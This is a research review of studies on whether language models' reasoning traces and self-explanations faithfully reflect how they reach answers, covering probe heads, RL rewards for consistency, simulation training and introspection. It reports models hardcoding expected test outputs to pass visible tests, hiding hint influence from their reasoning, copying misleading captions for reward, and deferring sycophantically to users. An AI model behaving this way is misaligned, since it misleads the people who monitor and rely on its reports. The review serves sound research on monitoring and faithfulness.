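In the Lean experiment, GPT-2 had to say whether Lean would accept a short proof. The head trained on the rationale's states was right every time, so the verdict was available in those states. The model often failed to use it, and its own claims were right only 64% of the time, compared with 52.5% without the added loss.

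False rationales also easily misled the head. When a correct proof came with a rationale that described a mistake, the head predicted that Lean would reject the proof. The rationales came from small sets of stock phrases for each kind of error, so their wording revealed the verdict, much as it did in e-SNLI. The head detects the rationale's claim about the proof, whether or not that claim is true.

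The same problem may affect the result on the board game Go. The head had to sort positions into ten ranges of win probability based on commentary. It was right 81.1% of the time with the added loss and 25.1% without it. According to the paper's appendix, a program wrote the commentary from templates that used the game engine's win probability, although another passage attributes the commentary to human experts. If a program did write it, the head may just have recovered the win probability used to generate the text.

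In a fact-checking experiment, a head that read only the evidence was about 44% accurate, compared with about 84% for heads that could see the statement being checked. But the evidence-only head was a better test of whether the model had used the evidence. When the researchers changed the evidence and kept the statement, it followed the change 46% of the time, compared with 34% for the others.

### Right claims beside the wrong explanation

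The code experiment produced the widest gap between internal states and words. The models had to explain short programs and make twelve claims about each, such as how its running time grows. The head predicted the claims from the explanation's internal states with 28.6% accuracy without the added loss and 98.6% with it.

Yet the explanations described other programs. For selection sort, which repeatedly moves the smallest remaining item into place, a model made the right claims but its explanation was "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass". The explanations gave the correct running time in about 18% of cases, below the 33% expected from guessing among the three options.

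Ananthula and Kumarappan deliberately paired each training program with the wrong explanation, so the ordinary loss taught the models to write irrelevant prose. They argue that the gap between program and explanation is nonetheless structural, because raising the weight of the added loss from 1 to 10,000 left the prose unchanged. But the added loss had already fallen almost to zero in the first round of training, and it never rewarded accurate words. The experiment doesn't establish how often the gap would appear with matching explanations.

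It does prove that the head can score almost perfectly while the explanation describes the wrong thing. When the researchers gave the head only the model's word probabilities instead of its hidden states, accuracy fell to 55%. Much of the information was therefore in the model's activity at those positions rather than in the words it was writing. An auditor who relied on the head would miss the error in the explanation, but anyone who compared the prose with the program would see it immediately.

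### Rewarding agreement between reasoning and answer

Ananthula and Kumarappan suggest reinforcement learning as a remedy because it can reward the text that the model itself writes. The effect depends on what is rewarded. One of Valmeekam and colleagues' maze models produced valid traces less often after training that rewarded only the path, not the trace, and something similar happened with questions about images.

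Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen vision-language model on questions about counting, spatial relations and geometry. The full reward required only a correct answer in the right format. Accuracy rose during training, but the model's answers agreed with its reasoning less often. Zhao and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean only this agreement, which a second language model judged. Results varied widely between repeated runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

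They then rewarded a correct answer only if the judge also found it consistent with the reasoning. This kept accuracy and consistency together, but the model began to accept misleading text too readily.

One possible fix was to train on misleading text. In earlier runs, Zhao and colleagues had added a caption or the beginning of a reasoning trace to 40% of the questions. Half of these additions were correct and half were wrong. The model got better at resisting wrong captions, but its consistency still declined. Combining this method with the consistency reward made training unstable, and the model often collapsed into copying.

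In one example, the image showed carrot sticks, but the caption called them celery sticks. A model trained with the altered questions alone wrote its own description of the image and answered correctly. A model also trained with the consistency reward repeated the caption as its reasoning and answered "celery sticks". Zhao and colleagues suggest that copying was an easy way to earn the reward, because copying correct added text produced a correct answer and reasoning that agreed with that answer.

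The courier would gain little from this reward, because templated verdicts already agree with the written comparison. The shortcut model would get the full reward for every parcel where the sender's name gives the right verdict.

### Changing what the model can learn from a reward

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave the reward alone and change how the model learns from it. They want information to pass from the question $q$ through the reasoning $r$ to the answer $a$, and they require three properties:

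- *Sufficiency.* The reasoning leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so the entropy $H(a\mid r)$ is low.
- *Completeness.* Once the reasoning is fixed, the question adds almost nothing, so $I(q;a\mid r)\approx 0$. This is the same idea as the condition behind CASE.
- *Necessity.* Changing the reasoning changes the answer.

They estimate the last two from how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the model's representation of each token. A large share of sensitivity to the question suggests a shortcut, and a large share to the reasoning suggests that the model uses its reasoning. To check these measures, they compared two models. When a hint changed the answer, one model's reasoning had acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and the other's 54.3%. The sensitivity measures ranked the two models in the expected order, while another measure of necessity ranked them in reverse. With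 only two models, an irrelevant measure would have a 50% chance of getting the order right.

Jia and colleagues tried four changes to reinforcement learning.

| Method | What changes during each training update |
|---|---|
| Update mask | The answer can't draw directly on the question |
| Gradient mask | The answer can draw on the question, but training can't directly strengthen that connection |
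| CoT Gradient | Only the model's activity at reasoning tokens contributes directly to changes in its weights |
| FACT | Small, harmful disturbances make the model's representation of the question less dependable |

Unlike CASE, these methods let the trained model see the question when it answers, so any improvement has to come from what the model has learned. The methods also need no extra judge, and developers could combine them with rewards for informative traces.

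The first test used arithmetic problems with a hint, "A Stanford professor guessed" followed by a number. The hint was right 75% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model increasingly followed wrong hints, and its reasoning seldom contained the hinted number. All four methods made that number appear in the reasoning much more often. CoT Gradient also improved accuracy when the hint was wrong.

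A number can appear in the reasoning without influencing the answer, so Jia and colleagues changed the hint either in the question or in the reasoning. After ordinary training, the answer became more sensitive to the copy in the question. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, it was about equally sensitive to both copies, or more sensitive to the one in the reasoning. This is good evidence that the methods changed which text the answer depends on.

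In the second test, larger Gemma models had to repair faulty programs and earned a reward for passing visible tests. They learned to cheat by listing the expected output for each test. Nearly all their programs passed the visible tests, but only about 32% of the 4-billion-parameter model's programs passed the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the reasoning almost never contained the list, and the gradient mask didn't help. The other three methods made the list appear in the reasoning much more often, but the cheating continued. A monitor that reads the finished program would gain little from this, since the program also contains the list.

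The third test is more relevant to monitoring because an answer alone doesn't reveal that a hint influenced it. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on mathematics without hints, then given wrong hints during testing. CoT Gradient matched ordinary training in accuracy, and models trained by either method followed the hints about equally often. During ordinary training, the model's reasoning became less and less likely to mention the hints it followed. With CoT Gradient, explicit mentions stayed stable and looser mentions levelled off at about 90%. The looser figure may overstate how often the model acknowledged the hints if, as in the arithmetic test, it counts any reasoning that contains the hinted number. A model that follows a hint gives that number as its answer, so stating the answer in its reasoning would count as a mention.

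Jia and colleagues' three properties can also hold when a step is false. The courier model has all three when it writes "more" because the sender is Brandt and then bases its verdict on that word. Checking the steps would catch the error on the first light Brandt parcel, but on heavy ones, where "more" is true, the model would pass both kinds of test.

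## What changes when explanations are filled in from the model's own behaviour?

The courier's program never queries the model, so its explanations can describe the tariff correctly but misstate how the model decides. A different program could remove one field of Brandt's record at a time, check which removal changes the model's verdict, and insert that field into a template such as "The verdict depends on the [field]."

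| Model | Explanation derived from the tariff | Explanation derived from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Step-using | 7 is more than 5 | The verdict depends on the weight |
| Decide-first | 7 is more than 5 | The verdict depends on the weight |
| Shortcut | 7 is more than 5 | The verdict depends on the sender |

The wording is as rigid as before, but the slot now holds a measured fact about the model, so the shortcut model gets a different explanation from the other two. The step-using and decide-first models still get the same explanation as each other, because removing a field doesn't test whether the model used its written steps.

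### Finding the word that mattered

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained two Tulu-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on explanations of this kind. The models judged the sentiment of social media posts, sorted news headlines by topic, and decided whether one sentence implies another. For each input $x$ and prediction $\hat y$, a program replaced one word $w$ at a time with "[REDACTED]" and measured how far the probability of the prediction fell:

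$$I(w\mid x)=p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid x_{-w})$$

One of their sentences is "I hate waking up early", which the model calls negative. The probabilities below are invented.

| Word removed | Probability of "negative" | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.95 | – |
| I | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| hate | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| waking | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| up | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| early | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The program puts the most influential word into a fixed template in one of three styles. The *attribution* style names the word ("hate"). The *redaction* style repeats the sentence without it ("I [REDACTED] waking up early"). The *counterfactual* style replaces it with a word, supplied by a Tulu-2 model, that should change the prediction ("I love waking up early").

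Doi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 50,000 of these explanations at a time, mixed with 10,000 of the models' original training examples to limit forgetting. They tested each explanation by editing the input as the explanation indicated and rerunning the model. They counted the explanation as faithful if the prediction changed.

| Style and task | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
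|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, sentiment | 0.120 | 0.300 | 0.140 | 0.255 |
| Attribution, implication | 0.199 | 0.457 | 0.177 | 0.299 |
| Attribution, news | 0.248 | 0.199 | 0.185 | 0.281 |
| Redaction, sentiment | 0.102 | 0.271 | 0.110 | 0.204 |
| Redaction, implication | 0.244 | 0.355 | 0.317 | 0.306 |
| Redaction, news | 0.237 | 0.323 | 0.149 | 0.265 |
| Counterfactual, sentiment | 0.173 | 0.241 | 0.303 | 0.595 |
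| Counterfactual, implication | 0.076 | 0.170 | 0.243 | 0.192 |
| Counterfactual, news | 0.087 | 0.249 | 0.049 | 0.417 |

As a comparison, the same models were also trained on the correct answers to each task. This raised the 7B model's accuracy on sentiment from 73.7% to 89.6% but barely improved its explanations of its own behaviour, whose attribution score rose only from 0.120 to 0.126.

The 7B model scored 0.300, close to the most it could learn from its training labels, which scored only 0.342 on the same test. Both scores are low because often no single word decides a prediction. If a post contains both "hate" and "awful", removing either one may leave the model's confidence unchanged, so even the best one-word explanation fails.

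Scores fell in three of the 18 cases. Two of the drops, both in the 13B model on implication, are partly due to Doi and colleagues excluding explanations that broke the format, as most did before training. The untrained model produced 536 usable counterfactuals out of about 5,000, and about 130 of those were faithful. The trained model produced 4,874, of which about 940 were faithful, although the score fell from 0.243 to 0.192. The exclusions don't explain the 7B model's drop on news headlines, because nearly all its explanations were usable both before and after training.

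### How far the training transfers

Models trained to name one word also did better when they could name several. In the attribution style, the 7B model's sentiment score rose from 0.216 to 0.451. Training the 13B model to name words in the sentiment task raised its attribution scores by 0.072 on implication and 0.044 on news, but the redaction and counterfactual styles transferred poorly to other tasks.

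Doi and colleagues also report transfer between explanation styles, for example from naming the important word to deleting it. The evidence is weaker than it appears, because only 175 of 5,000 redactions met the format conditions after attribution training on sentiment, and only one did on news.

The models may have learned a trick, such as naming the most emotional word. Doi and colleagues argue against this by noting that the model trained on sentiment favoured "not", "hate" and "love" for sentiment, but "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" for news. This rules out a fixed list of words but not a more flexible trick, because any model that can do the task can guess which word in a headline indicates the topic without using any information about its own predictions.

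### Separating the form from the facts

A swapped-label control answers that objection better. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, trained models to end each response with a line that begins "RELIED ON:" and names whatever outside information the answer depended on, or "none". When a user suggests an answer and the model gives it, the researchers ask the same question four more times without the suggestion. If the model gives that answer at most once, they count the suggestion as influential. If it gives it three or four times, they count the suggestion as having made no difference. They discard cases where it gives the answer twice.

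The training data keeps the model's own reasoning and answer and changes only the last line. The researchers score that line by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of influential suggestions the model credits and the share of irrelevant ones it leaves out. Guessing scores 0.50.

Training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86. When each training example carried a line from another example chosen at random, the model stayed at chance. It learned to write the line but not to fill it in correctly. Swapping traces did not cause a similar failure in the maze experiments, but here the score directly measures what the model fills in.

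A simple rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it already scores between 0.76 and 0.89. Among answers that agree, the rule cannot distinguish influential suggestions from irrelevant ones, but the trained models could. They were wrong about one response in six, mostly because they mistook agreement with a suggestion for dependence on it. Training on user suggestions alone made the models worse at crediting other sources, such as retrieved passages.

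### Training a model to describe its own internals

The measured facts can also be about the model's internals. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to answer three kinds of question.

| Question | Source of the correct answer | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does this internal feature respond to? | Published descriptions, which automated tools had written | City names |
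| What if activity from another input replaced part of the model's activity? | The researchers make the replacement and record the output | The output would change to "Italy" |
| What if the hint were removed from this question? | The researchers run the model without the hint | The output would remain "C" |

A *feature* here is a direction in the model's internal activity that tends to become active on related inputs. Li and colleagues ask the model about a feature by feeding it the feature in place of a word. Answers to the other two questions follow fixed templates, with one sentence for "would change" and another for "would remain unchanged".

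They then compared models explaining themselves with models explaining each other. The table shows how often the whole answer was right.

| Model explained | Question | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Replaced activity | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Replaced activity | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Removed hint | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Removed hint | 63.8% | 56.7% |

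Without training, Qwen was right only 5.0% of the time about replaced activity and 8.9% of the time about removed hints.

Li and colleagues kept the original model fixed and trained a copy to explain it. Training may change the copy's own behaviour, but the labels and the test always refer to the original. They acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense, but argue that explaining the original model is more useful.

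They attribute the advantage to *privileged access*, meaning that a model can use information about its own workings that other models lack. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) cites an earlier result consistent with this, in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on its outputs did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, mentions a negative result, in which models could estimate the setting that controls randomness in their own output no better than they could for other models.

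Li and colleagues' results could have more mundane explanations. On the hint questions, Qwen can work out what it would say without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question, whereas Llama has to guess what mistakes Qwen would make. For internal features, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that a model naturally works in its own representational space, while any other model needs a translation first. Li and colleagues' data fit this well. Two models closely related to the explained Llama model described its features as well as it did, scoring about 77 out of 100 against its 76. A Llama model almost nine times larger scored 64, or 74 when the researchers first trained a translation between the two models' internal activity.

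This means the advantage comes from similarity, and a developer could get much of it from a closely related model, though the explanations are no less accurate.

### Do attributions help a reader?

An explanation can name the right word and still be of little use. Hong and Roth tested this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), using questions about Wikipedia passages. A judge, GPT-5-mini, saw a model's answer to one question and predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage, with or without an explanation of the first answer. Some explanations were templates filled in with the most influential words or sentences, and the model wrote the others itself.

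| Explanation | Change in the judge's accuracy, across three models |
|---|---|
| Template naming the top word | −1.1 to +0.6 points |
| Template quoting the top sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 points |
| Attribution rewritten fluently by a language model | +1.7 to +2.4 points |
| Model's explanation, written after the answer | +2.8 to +4.5 points |
| Model's chain of thought | +18.4 to +24.0 points |

A single word such as "hate" didn't help the judge predict the model's answers, and neither did more fluent wording. The chain of thought helped most, but largely because it contained information about the passage. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by 18.2 on average, so only the difference of about 6 points can reflect something specific to Llama.

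### Rewarding reasoning that predicts behaviour

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use this kind of prediction as a training signal for the reasoning trace rather than for a separate explanation. Their main experiments use two-option questions with an added cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer.

1. They prepare each question with and without the cue.
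2. The model answers both versions, writing out its reasoning.
3. A second language model, the *simulator*, reads the cued question with the model's reasoning and answer. It then predicts the model's answer to the version without the cue. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful.
4. An untrained copy of the model rewrites unfaithful reasoning to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts to make the simulator's prediction right.
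5. The model trains on the good and bad examples, and the process starts again with fresh samples, for up to six rounds.

With $x$ as the question, $r^+,y^+$ as faithful reasoning and its answer, and $r^-,y^-$ as an unfaithful pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-R\log p(r^+,y^+\mid x)-\lambda R\log\big(1-p(r^-,y^-\mid x)+\epsilon\big)$$

The first term makes faithful reasoning more likely, and the second, with $\lambda=0.4$, makes unfaithful reasoning less likely. $R$ gives extra weight to reasoning that changes whether the simulator gets the answer right, compared with when it is given only the answer. $\epsilon$ is a small number for numerical stability.

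Hase and Potts measure success by the *G-mean*:

$$\text{G-mean}=\sqrt{\text{share of influenced answers caught}\times(1-\text{false alarm rate})}$$

After training, the monitor's G-mean for gpt-oss-120b rose by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. A monitor that never flags the cue scores zero on this measure. On the implication task, the monitor caught 87% of influenced answers after training, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. For a large Qwen model, training gained about 36 points, compared with about 11 for the best of four prompts asking for more faithful reasoning.

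In one example, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat the last doughnut, which her husband had been saving, and says she thinks she wasn't. Before training, the model's reasoning played down the offence and agreed with her, with no sign that her opinion had changed its answer. After training, the model argued that eating the doughnut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and again agreed with her.

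The training is meant to expose models' deference to cues, not reduce it. It could even make models defer more, because the most heavily weighted examples are mostly ones in which the cue changed the answer. Hase and Potts found that models did follow cues more often when the weight was too large, so they chose a weight that kept the rate roughly constant.

With the rewriting step, training reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours. Reinforcement learning against the same simulator, without rewriting, took more than ten hours. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the reasoning from an average of 137 words to 187, and it did worse on unfamiliar cues (about 67%, versus 81% with rewriting).

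### Where simulation training fails

Results were much weaker when the second question was a general variation on the first, for example with "most" changed to "least". The simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points on the implication task. On two of the other question sets, accuracy rose because the model's answers became easier to predict, not because its reasoning was more informative. Accuracy did not improve on a broad test of factual knowledge.

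Another experiment suggests why. Hase and Potts moved the cue to the second question, so the model had to explain in advance how a cue would affect it and could only guess which cue to discuss. A short trace can't address every "what if" question a reader might ask about an answer.

Cues against an option, such as a fake comment in the question marking it as incorrect, were also a problem. The G-mean rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one, even though the model fitted its training examples perfectly. A model can therefore learn to report influence towards an option while still failing to report influence away from one. Hase and Potts connect this to language models' known trouble with negation.

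### Can the labels go stale?

All these methods measure a model and then change it by training it. Suppose the courier's program finds that the shortcut model depends on the sender and trains it to give that explanation. If the training also happens to make the model use the weight, the explanation becomes false.

Doi and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, but after attribution training on news headlines, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 53.2% and the 13B model's from 81.5% to 59.7%. Many of the attribution labels must therefore have described predictions that the models no longer made. This may be why the 7B model's attribution score fell on news, though the 13B model's score rose after a similar loss of accuracy.

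Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested the problem directly. They recorded how Qwen3-8B's answers changed when they removed a hint or other cue, and trained the model to describe those changes. They never updated the labels, but they added a penalty for drifting away from the original behaviour:

$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{-\log p(e\mid q)}_{\text{explanation}}+\lambda\,\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid x)\big)}_{\text{drift}}$$

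Here $e$ is the recorded explanation and $q$ is the question it answers. The second term is averaged over ordinary inputs $x$ and is zero if the trained model $p$ gives every answer $y$ the same probability as the original model $p_0$.

The model's behaviour still drifted somewhat, so the old labels no longer described it on some questions. On those questions, the trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour more often than they matched the old labels, so it had evidently learned something more general than its labels. The explanations matched current behaviour 79% of the time for multiple-choice questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals.

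Without the penalty, the result reversed and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. Even a small penalty produced the effect. Guo and colleagues think the labels have to stay roughly compatible with the model's behaviour throughout training. But they found evidence against this when they varied the learning rate, so other conditions probably matter too.

Hase and Potts avoid most of the problem by sampling the model's behaviour again before each round.

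### Can the measurements be wrong?

Removing one word at a time misses an important word if another word in the post supports the same prediction, as "awful" might for "hate". The program may then name an unimportant word instead. This error is systematic, so more data won't average it out. Doi and colleagues' main test can't detect it well because it removes words in the same way as the program that made the labels. The counterfactual style gives a slightly more independent check because it replaces a word instead of blanking it out.

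Labels for internal features can be wrong. Li and colleagues examined 100 of the trained model's descriptions that received the lowest score for agreement with the published label. They attributed about 44% of these disagreements to poor labels and about 27% to clear mistakes by the trained model. For example, one feature responded to phrases like "rather than". The published label described it as technical computing vocabulary, while the trained model correctly described it as marking contrasts. The label errors were apparently irregular enough here that the model could learn to give accurate descriptions despite them.

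Zhou and colleagues measure more dependably by using four repeated answers, and they discard unclear cases. But their labels show only whether the answer depends on the suggestion, not how the model used it. They also label a suggestion irrelevant if it only strengthens an answer the model would have given anyway.

### A report beside the reasoning

Most of these explanations are separate from the reasoning that produces the answer. Doi and colleagues ask for the word after the prediction, Zhou and colleagues put their line last, and Li and colleagues use a different copy of the model. A courier model could therefore still write misleading reasoning ("7 is more than 5"), add the surcharge because of Brandt's name, and then accurately report that the verdict depended on the sender.

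Guo and colleagues offer a partial reply. They copied the model's internal activity on one question into its processing of another, then measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. Across positions in the model, the two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. Although the explanation comes later, it seems to draw on much of the same internal activity as the answer.

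Extending the method to reasoning steps is harder. Doi and colleagues point out that each step would have to influence the later steps as well as the answer, so a program can't build a faithful trace by finding one influential word. Hase and Potts change the trace, but they reward it for predicting what the model would do without the cue. The model could earn that reward by reaching its answer as before and adding an honest admission. That would be enough for a monitor, but not for someone who wants the steps to be how the model actually reaches its answer.

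Training a model to be honest in its reasoning trace also doesn't necessarily make it honest in what it tells the user. Zhou and colleagues trained a model to acknowledge influence in its reasoning, and it did so with a balanced accuracy of 0.74. In the final line that users see, balanced accuracy stayed at 0.50.

A model can also become easier to describe by becoming worse at its task. For example, a model that surcharges every parcel could explain its decisions perfectly. Pres and colleagues recognise this risk and recommend combining such training with ordinary objectives, or with a penalty for drift like the one Guo and colleagues used. Li and colleagues add that, in high-stakes uses, self-descriptions should always be checked against direct experiments on the model.

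Both papers also suggest the opposite approach, which is to keep the explanation fixed and train the model's behaviour to match it. For the courier, the program would still derive "7 is more than 5, so the surcharge applies" from the tariff, but training would penalise the model whenever changing the sender's name changed the verdict.

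## Are rule-made explanations easier to read, and what do they cost?

People find rule-made explanations much easier to follow than the long traces that reasoning models write. But training on them may make a model answer fewer questions correctly, and the tidy explanations may lead readers to trust its answers more than they should. Several studies have measured the loss of accuracy. One recent study measured the excess trust, but it didn't test rule-made explanations.

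### A template with two slots

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) used questions about dates. The model gets a list of dated facts about a person and has to find what else was true at the same time. In one question, it has to find which position a man held while he was an auxiliary bishop. A program writes a short trace with two slots, one for how the two periods relate and one for the facts that contain the answer.

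| Trace | Relation | Fact | Answer in the training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | equal | titular bishop, 24 June 1997 | titular bishop |
| Incorrect | overlap | auxiliary bishop, 24 June 1997 | titular bishop |

A program can check each slot separately. The same three researchers fine-tuned small models on correct traces, on incorrect traces and on answers alone. They repeated this with reading-comprehension questions from MARCO and short artificial stories from bAbI, where the traces also had a classification step and a retrieval step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

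| Model and questions | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (1 billion), dates | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama (8 billion), dates | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Llama (1 billion), MARCO | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen (1.7 billion), MARCO | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Llama (1 billion), bAbI | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |
| Qwen (1.7 billion), bAbI | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |

Training on correct traces clearly beat training on answers alone only for Qwen on MARCO, where the answers-only model almost always failed. Correct traces did better than incorrect ones in four of these six cases, but on the date questions Qwen scored 63.9% with incorrect traces and 52.9% with correct ones.

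The incorrect traces are a weaker control than they seem, because the models didn't fully learn to write them. After training on incorrect traces, the larger Llama model still picked the right facts for the date questions 75% of the time, compared with 81% after training on correct traces, so its "incorrect" traces often contained the answer.

### What the 28% means

The researchers' headline result is that correct traces led to correct answers in only 28% of test cases. This is probably the share of all test problems on which both the trace and the answer were right, rather than the share of correct traces that were followed by a correct answer.

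The bAbI results support this reading. Trace and answer were both right on 22.6% of problems, and fewer than 6% of answers were wrong. Even if every wrong answer had followed a correct trace, almost 80% of correct traces would still have been followed by right answers. On another 71.5% of problems, the answer was right but the trace was incorrect, which is better evidence that the model could answer correctly without correct steps. On MARCO, trace and answer were both right on only 2.5% of problems, although about a third of the answers were right.

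The researchers also tested whether correct traces and correct answers tended to occur together. They found no significant association and concluded that the two are independent. A non-significant result doesn't prove independence, and they ran the test only on models trained to give correct answers after incorrect traces.

### What readers thought of the traces

For the reader study, Bhambri and colleagues compared the rule-made traces with DeepSeek-R1's own traces, summaries of those traces, and explanations written afterwards. GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries and explanations. They recruited 100 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid study participants, and gave each type of trace to 25 of them. (The paper's introduction mentions 125 people in five groups, but the results cover four.) Most participants had a university degree. Each read five questions with answers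 and traces.

After each trace, readers rated six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), so higher is better. At the end, they rated mental demand, effort and frustration from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), so lower is better.

| Rating | R1 traces | Summaries | Later explanations | Rule-made traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the six statements | 3.40 | 4.48 | 4.28 | 4.77 |
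| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The R1 traces did worst on every item. Their three workload ratings averaged 4.59, but their average interpretability rating of 3.39 was still above the midpoint of the scale, so readers found them tiring but not incomprehensible. Rule-made traces had the best average readability rating, but their average workload rating was no lower than that of summaries or later explanations.

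Two of the six statements are meant to measure faithfulness, but they cover whether the reasoning has major gaps and whether it fits the given facts, which is closer to validity. Readers can't tell from reading a trace whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. Even so, they agreed most strongly (4.86) that the rule-made traces helped them understand why the model reached its conclusion.

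The ratings for later explanations also give some reason for caution. In one of the five explanations, only one of a politician's two overlapping positions counted, whereas the R1 trace it was meant to explain had accepted both. Readers still gave the explanations an average of 4.29 for consistency with the facts.

### The missing comparison

Before the reader study, Bhambri and colleagues fine-tuned four models on each kind of trace. R1 traces led to the highest accuracy in three of the four, and rule-made traces did worse than summaries and later explanations. They conclude that developers should train models on whatever text works best and produce explanations for readers separately.

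The traces also differ in content, so this doesn't prove that readability itself lowers accuracy. In the bishop example, the R1 trace has more than 250 words and lists the date of every position before choosing one. The rule-made trace has fewer than 40 words. It states that the periods are equal and gives the right fact without comparing dates, so the model has to do the comparison internally. Patel advised showing the evidence before each verdict in search traces, and this template doesn't do that. A longer template that compared the dates one by one might be both readable and more useful for training, but the study didn't include one.

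### Copying solutions or practising on the problems

A program that generates problems can also be useful without its written solutions. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models on 10,000 generated arithmetic word problems. They compared supervised fine-tuning on the program's solutions, with steps such as "Define adult wolf in Maple Creek as r; so r = 2," with reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers.

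They tested the models on new arithmetic problems and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two Wikipedia passages. HotpotQA scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer.

| Model and test | Before | Fine-tuning on solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, arithmetic | 2.4% | 77.4% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, arithmetic | 13.5% | 77.4% | 85.3% |
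| Qwen3-0.6B, HotpotQA | 0.357 | 0.400 | 0.479 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HotpotQA | 0.594 | 0.576 | 0.666 |

Both methods taught the models arithmetic, but only reinforcement learning clearly improved both models on HotpotQA. Kabra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning overfitted the models to the arithmetic task. This is plausible, since a template for defining variables does little to help a model find facts in a passage.

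Part of the gain from reinforcement learning may come from learning the answer format. When Kabra and colleagues rewarded only the correct format, the larger model's HotpotQA score rose from 0.59 to 0.64, which is most of its gain in the table. They report that this training didn't help the Qwen3 models, but that is convincing only for the smaller one, whose score went from 0.36 to 0.38.

The comparison also covers only two small models and one set of solutions, with mostly default fine-tuning settings. When Kabra and colleagues trained larger models with reinforcement learning, the benefits for real questions were less consistent. They attribute this partly to limited computer memory, which forced them to use worse settings.

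Kabra and colleagues also checked the models' reasoning on other real questions with known intermediate answers. The correct intermediate answers appeared more often as reinforcement learning progressed. In the maze experiments, by contrast, rewarding only the final path could make valid traces rarer. However, Kabra and colleagues checked only whether an intermediate answer appeared, not whether the steps around it were valid.

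### Accuracy and calibration on 18 tasks

Training on explanations can lower accuracy even when they don't follow a template. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 18 tasks, with and without rationales before the answers. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept those that led to correct answers. Rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on all four sets of mathematics problems but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks.

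Zhu and colleagues replaced the rationales with 32 to 55 meaningless tokens on three tasks where rationales had lowered accuracy. Accuracy returned to about the level of training on answers alone, so the content of the rationales had caused the harm, not the extra text. They also examined 100 questions that only the model trained with rationales got wrong. Its reasoning was illogical in 57 cases, off topic in 18 and trivial in 23. The answer contradicted the reasoning in only two cases.

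Rationales helped most on hard tasks. Zhu and colleagues fitted a line relating the change in accuracy to the accuracy of the model trained on answers alone. The published formula has a plus sign where their results require a minus:

$$\text{change in accuracy}\approx 0.67-0.80\times\text{accuracy without rationales}$$

By this estimate, rationales stop helping once a model reaches about 84% accuracy without them. The courier's model can probably compare two weights more accurately than that, so the template might slightly lower its accuracy.

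By "reliability", Zhu and colleagues mean calibration, not whether the explanation is trustworthy. They sampled ten answers to each question and took the share that agreed with the most common answer as the model's confidence. They then grouped the questions by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\big|$$

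Here $n_m$ is the number of questions in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. A model that gives the same answer all ten times has 100% confidence. If it does this on every question but is right on only half of them, the error is 0.5.

On 12 of the 18 tasks, training with rationales led to better calibration than training on answers alone. On the five sets with the largest improvements, the average error was 0.059 with rationales and 0.506 without them.

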